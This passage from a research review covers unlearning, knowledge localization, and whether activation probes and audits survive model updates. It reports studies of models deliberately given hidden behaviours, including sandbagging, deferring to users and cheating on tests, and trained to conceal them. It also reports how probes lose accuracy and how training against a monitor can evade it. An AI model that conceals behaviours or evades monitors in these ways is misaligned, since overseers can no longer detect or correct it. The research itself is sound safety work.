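- **AlphaEdit**, which builds on ROME, edits MLP blocks in a few early and middle layers.
- **MemFlex** uses gradients to choose which modules to change.
- **SimNPO** trains the model to make the unwanted answers less likely, and can change weights throughout the network.

They compared these with a simple "oracle" method that was given the true location. This method changed only the weights in the correct set, increasing the model's error on the data to forget and reducing its error on the data to keep. The table shows the results for email addresses.

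| Measure | AlphaEdit | MemFlex | SimNPO | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B: forgotten text still reproduced | 63.2% | 36.8% | 17.7% | 1.6% |
| 1B: retained text reproduced | 58.8% | 98.0% | 100% | 100% |
| 1B: precision | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.515 | 0.915 |
| 7B: forgotten text still reproduced | 37.1% | 1.6% | 9.8% | 1.6% |
| 7B: retained text reproduced | 69.2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 7B: precision | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.512 | 0.911 |

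The existing methods were barely more precise than chance, if at all. This was not always visible in the output. In the larger model, for example, MemFlex left no more of the forgotten text than the oracle method did. But after further training on other people's details, many of the email addresses that AlphaEdit and MemFlex had suppressed came back. Fewer returned after SimNPO, and fewest after the oracle method. But SimNPO lowered the larger model's score on a general knowledge test by 25 to 31 points, while the oracle method never lowered that score by more than 1.5 points.

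Knowing the location therefore seems to help make removal last, although for phone and license numbers, SimNPO resisted the return of the data as well as the oracle method did. The oracle method also differed from the others in its training objective, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of location. A better control would apply the same objective to a different random 5 percent of the weights, as Lee and colleagues did with their wrong region, and then test whether the data returned.

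The low precision scores are also partly due to the test's design. The researchers scattered each group's weights at random, so every layer held roughly the same share of them. A method that selects whole layers or modules can't do much better than chance here, even if it would work well on knowledge concentrated in a few layers.

### Many places for the same kind of fact

The testbed is also evidence for multiple realizability, because several arbitrary, non-overlapping sets of weights could each store the same kind of personal data. In preliminary tests, sets made of whole attention heads and MLP neurons stored the data about as well as sets of scattered weights.

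The size of each group did matter. Neither model memorized enough when the researchers restricted each group to 1 or 2 percent of the weights, and even at 5 percent they memorized less than with unrestricted training. But training only a larger region can work about as well as training all the parameters, which is why Lee and colleagues chose 10 percent of the value vectors.

This is evidence of what is possible, but ordinary training may not scatter facts in this way. It is also stronger evidence about weights than about mechanisms. Restricting which weights can change doesn't restrict which components take part in recall, since the frozen weights still do most of the computation. In the ten-input example, we could store the name in the fifth and sixth weights instead of the first two, and the same neuron would give the same output. By Polger and Shapiro's test, the two versions may differ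 too little to count as separate realizers. In a stricter experiment, we would store the same facts in different parts of two copies of a model, then use activation patching to see whether the copies recall them with different components.

Removal can fail simply because the knowledge is stored in different weights than expected. Resetting the first two weights would not remove a name stored in the fifth and sixth.

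### How planted storage compares with natural storage

Memories formed during ordinary pretraining seem to be less evenly spread than the planted ones. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) studied passages that Pythia models had learned to repeat word for word. They estimated how much each weight had contributed to learning these passages. The contributions were spread across the model but peaked in the lower layers.

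They then set the most influential weights to zero, excluding the input embeddings. In the 1-billion-parameter model, zeroing 0.002% of the weights was enough to stop the model from repeating the sampled passages, with little effect on its predictions for other text. In models of up to 1 billion parameters, intervening on a single attention head could also be enough.

The head may be a shared mechanism for reciting text rather than the place where each passage is stored, so this result may support localized removal less than it appears to. Eichin and colleagues suggest that such a mechanism forms in the first layer early in training. Disabling it could stop word-for-word repetition while leaving the information available in other forms. The researchers tested only verbatim recall and left open how robust the intervention is.

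Memorized natural text can also be harder to separate from a model's general abilities. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) trained small models on short stories, repeating 100 of them 128 times. In a second set of models, the repeated stories also contained random strings of tokens. They then tried to find and remove the neurons responsible for the memorized text. Removing the ordinary stories damaged the models' general language ability more than removing the random strings did. They also proved that, in a simplified network, gradient descent doesn't settle on a solution that keeps memorization separate from the features used for general prediction.

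License and phone numbers resemble the random strings more than the stories, so results from planted personal data may make removal look easier than it would be for ordinary text or broad subjects. Removal can also be harder for some items than for others of the same kind. In the July testbed, the few email addresses that returned after SimNPO in the larger model were mostly the same ones that returned after the oracle method. Cheng (2026), in *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*, found that easily unlearned items relied on short pathways in the early and middle parts of a model, while items that were hard to unlearn relied on longer pathways extending closer to the output. The email addresses that returned might have used these longer pathways, but nobody has checked.

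### Entanglement and collateral damage

Two kinds of knowledge are entangled when they share representations, pathways or weights. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (September 2026) tested whether entanglement increases the collateral damage from removing knowledge. They trained six language models, each with 254 million parameters, on the same Wikipedia articles. They varied how separately the models represented biology, which made up about 3.7 percent of the training text.

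Each model had one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons in every layer reserved for biology. For part of training, biology articles could update only these components, and the model had to process some of the other articles with them switched off. The share of training steps with these restrictions ranged from none in one model to all in another. By three measures, biology became more separate as the share grew, with the largest change between 40 and 60 percent.

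Wybitul and colleagues then applied three unlearning methods to every model, without giving the methods any information about the reserved components. They compared the damage to unrelated knowledge after the same amount of forgetting:

| Unlearning method | What it does | Damage in the most entangled model, relative to the most separated models |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | Raises the error on biology text | About 4 times as much |
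| RMU | Scrambles the internal representations of biology text | About 4 times as much |
| Weight divergence regularization | Moves the weights away from their original values while training on the text to keep | About 1.3 times as much |

The 1.3-fold difference is uncertain because the error ranges overlapped. RMU did very little damage in any of the models, so its fourfold difference is small in absolute terms. For subjects close to biology, such as medicine and chemistry, weighted gradient ascent again did about four times as much damage in the most entangled model, but the damage from RMU followed no clear pattern.

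All six models had the same data and unlearning methods, so these can't explain the differences. But the researchers acknowledge that their training procedure may have changed more than entanglement. It also concentrated biology knowledge in a few components, so location could have contributed. Lee and colleagues found that targeting the correct region gave no better balance between forgetting and retention, which makes this less likely, although they used different models and tested planted facts.

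Knowledge is harder to remove completely when it is entangled with other abilities, meaning that the same components support both. An engineer may have to change many components to be sure the knowledge is gone, and each change does more damage if the component is shared. The engineer may then have to stop while the model can still use the knowledge through other components.

One alternative is to choose where the knowledge is stored during training. Ghosal and colleagues first tried a strict separation: repeated stories could update only a designated group of neurons, and all other text updated the rest. The model learned more slowly, and removing the designated neurons still hurt its performance because the other neurons had come to depend on them.

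Removal worked better when all text could update the shared neurons and each repeated story also activated its own set of extra neurons. In tests on models of 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, removing the extra neurons eliminated more than half of the models' advantage on the repeated stories, and the models still predicted new text as well as normally trained ones. The remaining advantage suggests that the shared neurons also stored part of those stories.

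## What this means for monitoring and auditing models

Developers who can't be sure they have removed an unwanted behavior can still watch for it. A monitor checks a model's activations while the model runs, usually with a probe. An audit searches for hidden behaviors before people rely on the model. Multiple realizability is less of a problem for monitoring than for editing or unlearning, because a probe reads the residual stream, regardless of which heads or MLP blocks wrote the signal there. The signal must still lie in the direction the probe measures.

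Someone who says that a probe works could be making any of three claims, and each needs a different kind of sameness:

| Claim | What has to match |
|---|---|
| The probe works on the model that researchers fitted it to | Nothing between networks, but the signal must hold up on new kinds of prompt |
| It still works after further training | The direction, in the same coordinates, and the range of scores if the alarm threshold is fixed |
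| It works on an independently trained model | The representation, up to a map that someone has to fit |

### One model, new prompts

Probes are usually evaluated by their AUC. For a probe that detects harmful requests, this is the probability that it scores a random harmful request higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

A high AUC on familiar prompts is weak evidence even for the first claim. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, fitted probes to four base models using XSTest, which pairs harmless questions, such as how to kill a Python process, with harmful ones that use the same alarming words. On question types left out of training, the probes scored 0.88 to 0.93, while a classifier that used only the text scored 0.73. On prompts from another benchmark, the probes scored 0.67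 to 0.84 and the text classifier 0.64. The probes also flagged 29 to 42 percent of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful, so they were partly detecting how harmful a prompt sounded.

Deception probes also work better on some models than on others. *Telling FIBS* (2026) tested probes on eight model organisms that denied having a hidden goal. The AUC was between 0.90 and 0.997 for five of them but only 0.63 for a "math-sandbagger". *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) reported that many models trained to lie didn't hold the belief they were denying. When researchers built models with verified beliefs, activation-based detectors did much worse, but a judge that read the models' written reasoning still did well.

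### The same model after further training

Fine-tuning can break a probe without destroying the information the probe detects. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, fitted probes to two instruction-tuned models and applied them unchanged after 12 kinds of update. Quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits, lowered the AUC by 0.05 or more in about 2 percent of tests. LoRA fine-tuning did so in 43 percent, and LoRA on a quantized model in 54 percent.

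The damage depended heavily on what the probe detected. Across all the updates, the AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 57 percent of tests for probes that detect personal information, but in only 8 percent for probes trained on XSTest. In 42 cases, Duan fitted new probes to the updated models, and these probes recovered a median of 98 percent of the lost performance, so the information was usually still there but in a different direction.

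Tsatsos found that probes still worked after much heavier training. Each base model had two successors, a chat model and a reasoning model trained on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek-R1. The direction separating safe from unsafe prompts rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, yet the old probe's AUC on XSTest changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. XSTest was also the most stable of Duan's four tasks, so the two studies are compatible. Probes for other subjects might not have worked as well after the same training.

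Such a rotation does little harm because the old probe keeps most of the separation between safe and unsafe prompts. If the two sets of prompts form round clouds of points, rotating the line between the clouds by an angle θ leaves the old probe with cos θ times the original separation. At 30 degrees, that is 87 percent, which would lower an AUC of 0.92 only to about 0.89. On the reasoning models, the old probes kept 88 to 98 percent of the separation, more than cos θ would give. Part of the rotation may have been in directions that don't affect the probes' scores.

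A probe can keep its AUC after a model update and still fail in use, because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores, while an alarm depends on whether a score crosses a threshold. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set thresholds to flag 1 percent of harmless prompts, then measured the share flagged after public model updates. It at least doubled in 10 of 18 tests and fell by half or more in one. In the worst case it rose from 1.01 to 15.12 percent, although the AUC never changed by more than 0.0058.

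For example, if the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve and an update raises every score by 1.3 standard deviations, the share of harmless prompts above the threshold rises from 1 percent to 15 percent. The AUC doesn't change because the order of the scores stays the same.

The remedy depends on whether the direction or the threshold has failed. Duan repaired the direction by running unlabeled prompts through the old and new models and fitting a map between their activations. This fixed all 111 damaged cases, by the fairly lenient standard of recovering half the lost AUC or reaching 0.70. But Shire and Kim found that such maps often left the false-alarm rate wrong. With one kind of map, it was off by more than a factor of 1.5 in every case. Resetting the threshold using stored harmless prompts restored the intended rate in all nine tests in the first phase of their study.

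A probe can also stay accurate while the behavior changes. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked six base models and their post-trained versions whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. Probes separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' answers did not, and post-training made the answers worse on average. In a second task, which asked whether negated statements were true, probes were close to perfect in every model, but several base models failed to use this information in their answers. Post-training corrected that. A probe for a property of the text can't detect such changes, because they affect how the model uses the information.

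Steering vectors partly survive fine-tuning as well. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained vectors that improve mathematical reasoning and exchanged them between versions of the same model. Vectors trained on the instruction-tuned or mathematics versions improved the base models 28 to 74 percent as much as the base models' own vectors did. The direction is similar enough to help, but someone who relied on the old vector would get a weaker effect than expected.

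### Independently trained models

For the same geometric reason, an unchanged probe should fail on an independently trained model. McCann's reruns differed by what looked like a random rotation, and in a space with thousands of dimensions, a random rotation turns most directions by nearly 90 degrees. The cosine of 90 degrees is 0, so the probe would lose almost all of the separation.

The available tests fit this prediction. Tsatsos cites work at Anthropic on sleeper agents, models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears. Directions for detecting them worked across models that had different hidden goals but shared a base model, and failed across different base models. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) swapped ordinary probes between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which have the same width and depth,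 and the probes did no better than chance.

Bakker and Louizos avoided the problem by describing each activation by its angles to the activations for a fixed set of 300 or 600 example prompts, called anchors. For example, if a prompt's activation is (1, 0) and two anchors' activations are (0, 1) and (1, 1), the angles are 90 and 45 degrees. If another model's activations are the same but rotated by a quarter turn, the prompt is at (0, 1) and the anchors are at (−1, 0) and (−1, 1), but the angles are the same. A probe trained on the angles can therefore work on both models.

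They measured how much of its above-chance performance a probe kept after the move. For example, if a probe's AUC falls from 0.95 to 0.86, its margin above chance falls from 0.45 to 0.36, so it keeps 80 percent. On average, probes kept 91 percent when identifying the right answer to trivia questions, 88 percent when predicting whether a model would solve a math problem, and 85 percent when detecting unsafe responses.

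These averages include some complete failures. On OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the transferred mathematics probe had an AUC of 0.52, while a probe trained on that model reached about 0.79. The information was present, but the decision rule learned from other models didn't work on this one.

Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, instead used 600 unlabeled sentences to fit a rotation between each pair of models. They tested six models from four families, reading the activations 60 percent of the way through each network. This depth is within the range where individual heads are hardest to match between reruns. Probes for three properties of the input still kept 94 to 99.5 percent of their above-chance performance when transferred between models, so directions can match closely even at this depth.

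More flexible maps fitted the sentences better than rotations but moved the probes less well. Alpman and Altun attribute this to directions that vary little in ordinary text. A flexible map can shrink those directions with almost no effect on its overall fit, but a probe may depend on them. A rotation can't shrink any direction within the space it maps. How well a map fits neutral text is therefore a poor guide to whether a particular monitor will still work after it is moved.

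Probes for a model's own behavior transferred less well between models than probes for its input. When Alpman and Altun trained a probe to predict whether a model would change its answer to match a user's opinion, the AUC fell from 0.82 on the original model to 0.62 on others. A simpler probe, based on the difference between average activations, fell from 0.78 to 0.71. On prompts where the user's opinion contradicted the model, nearly all of the simpler probe's loss arose because the models deferred to the user on different prompts. If one model defers about history and another about medicine, a probe that predicts when the first will defer will be wrong about the second, however good the map is. Bechtel and Mundale's point applies here too, since the models share "sycophancy" only when we describe it coarsely. But on the full set of prompts, a poor match between directions accounted for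 69 percent of the loss. The test covered only 32 claims and four models, so these proportions are rough.

Transferring a steering vector to another model is a stricter test than transferring a probe, because the new model has to respond to the direction as well as contain it. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) proposes using a learned map to transfer steering vectors from a small model to a larger one in the same family. Alpman and Altun limited their study to probes because their early attempts to write mapped activations back into a model had failed.

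### AuditBench and the route to a hidden behavior

An auditor has a harder task than someone who monitors for a known behavior, because the auditor doesn't know what to look for. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, tested whether the way a model acquires a hidden behavior affects how easy it is to find. They gave Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 behaviors at a time, such as deferring to mistaken users, opposing AI regulation, or inventing citations. They installed each behavior in two ways:

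- **Demonstrations:** SFT on 3,000 conversations that showed the behavior and 3,000 ordinary ones.
- **Synthetic documents:** training on 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which the model had shown the behavior.

The models often disclosed the behavior when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. They used automated prompts to elicit disclosures, then had another model rewrite the answers without the revealing parts. They trained one version of each model with SFT on the rewritten answers and another with KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimization), a relative of preference optimization that learns from good and bad examples without pairing them. The original disclosures served as the bad examples. With 14 behaviors, two ways of installing each, and two ways of discouraging disclosure, there were 56 models in total.

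An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. In each run it could make ten guesses about the behavior, and the run succeeded if any guess was right. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 percent of runs on models trained with documents and then SFT, but in 22.2 percent of runs on models trained with demonstrations and then KTO.

The usefulness of white-box tools, which use a model's activations, also depended on how the model was trained. The table compares their average success with that of an agent that could only chat with the model.

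| Source of the behavior | Training against confession | Change in success with white-box tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | SFT | Up 6.7 points, from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Demonstrations | SFT | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | KTO | Down 3.5 points |
| Demonstrations | KTO | Down 3.8 points |

The best tool, which needed no access to activations, used a helper model to write many openings for the target model to continue as plain text, outside the chat format. This raised the agent's success rate from 35.5 to 58.0 percent across all 56 models, and the rate exceeded 80 percent on models trained with documents. But on the hardest group, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points, and 9 of the 12 tools made the agent less successful than chat alone.

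A tool that works on one kind of model organism may therefore fail on another with the same behavior. Averaged over all the behaviors, SAEs gave little benefit on any of the four kinds of model. But on the model trained with documents and SFT to oppose AI regulation, the agent found the opposition in 8 of 16 runs with an SAE and in 1 of 16 with chat alone. A team that tested only this model might conclude that SAEs are good at exposing hidden political views. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on models trained by many routes, since nobody knows which route most resembles how a future model might acquire a hidden behavior.

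These results are weaker evidence that different training puts a behavior in different components. Sheshadri and colleagues didn't compare the components. Training on documents also teaches a model descriptions of its behavior, which may be easier to draw out than the behavior itself. The agent missed some evidence that the tools provided, too. In a model that cheated on programming tests, an SAE revealed features for the format of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. There was also only one model for each combination of behavior and training, so the difference for any single behavior might not appear again if the experiment were repeated.

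### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Model organisms may also be unusually easy to audit with white-box tools. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 of them, including models trained to believe false facts and models with emergent misalignment. They ran each model, and the same model before finetuning, on 10,000 unrelated texts and averaged the difference in middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens.

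This difference revealed the subject of the fine-tuning. When the researchers translated it into words for a model trained on false facts about baking, the results included "Culinary". When they added the difference to a model's activations, the model wrote text that resembled its training data. An AI agent with this information and at most five exchanges with the models identified the general subject of training for 91 percent of the organisms. The best agent without it did so for 39 percent, even with 50 exchanges.

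Minder and colleagues think the traces come from overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can reduce its error by shifting its activations toward baking regardless of the text. Undoing the shift made the models worse at predicting their fine-tuning data. In two of the three models tested, it also made them better at predicting ordinary text, as we would expect if the shift came from overfitting.

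Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the trace. Adding one ordinary text for every ten training documents reduced it substantially, and when the two were mixed in equal amounts, the agents could no longer reliably identify the subject. However, the mixing also made the models learn the false facts less well, especially Llama 3.2 1B. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace.

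A tool that detects these traces may therefore be detecting that the training data was narrow, not the mechanism behind a behavior. If so, it could fail on a model that learned the same behavior from more varied data. Half of the conversations in AuditBench's demonstration training were ordinary, which may be one reason white-box tools helped less on the models trained that way.

### Whether multiple realizability defeats the causal approach

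Much of interpretability assumes that we can divide a network into causal parts, learn what each part does, and use that knowledge to predict and control the whole. Some safety researchers argue that multiple realizability limits this entire approach, not only particular tools. Their main evidence is that a network's activations can change greatly while its behavior stays the same, and they also cite self-repair. They reason that if a behavior isn't tied to particular activations or components, understanding its current mechanism won't guarantee that we can recognize or prevent it when a different mechanism produces it. They expect the problem to grow as models get larger.

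One reply is that pressure designed to change a network's activations shows that other realizers are possible, but not that ordinary training usually produces them. The transfer results suggest that the range of realizers is much narrower in practice. Tsatsos's probes still worked after post-training, and Alpman and Altun's worked on other developers' models after a rotation. This reply is weaker if developers use a monitor's output as a training signal, because training then rewards activations that the monitor doesn't flag.

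A second reply is that a monitor doesn't have to work on every possible realizer, because developers can refit it and check it on each new model. In Duan's tests, refitting recovered almost all of the lost performance. Alpman and Altun found that a fresh probe needed only about 4 to 57 labeled examples from the new model, depending on the task, to match one transferred from another model. Self-repair also doesn't show that causal methods are useless, since researchers discovered it through ablation.

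Refitting a probe requires labeled examples of the behavior. Developers can collect these for harmful requests or personal information, but not for a hidden behavior that nobody has noticed. They can instead fit a probe to model organisms with similar behaviors, but it must then work across training routes, where AuditBench's white-box tools were least dependable.
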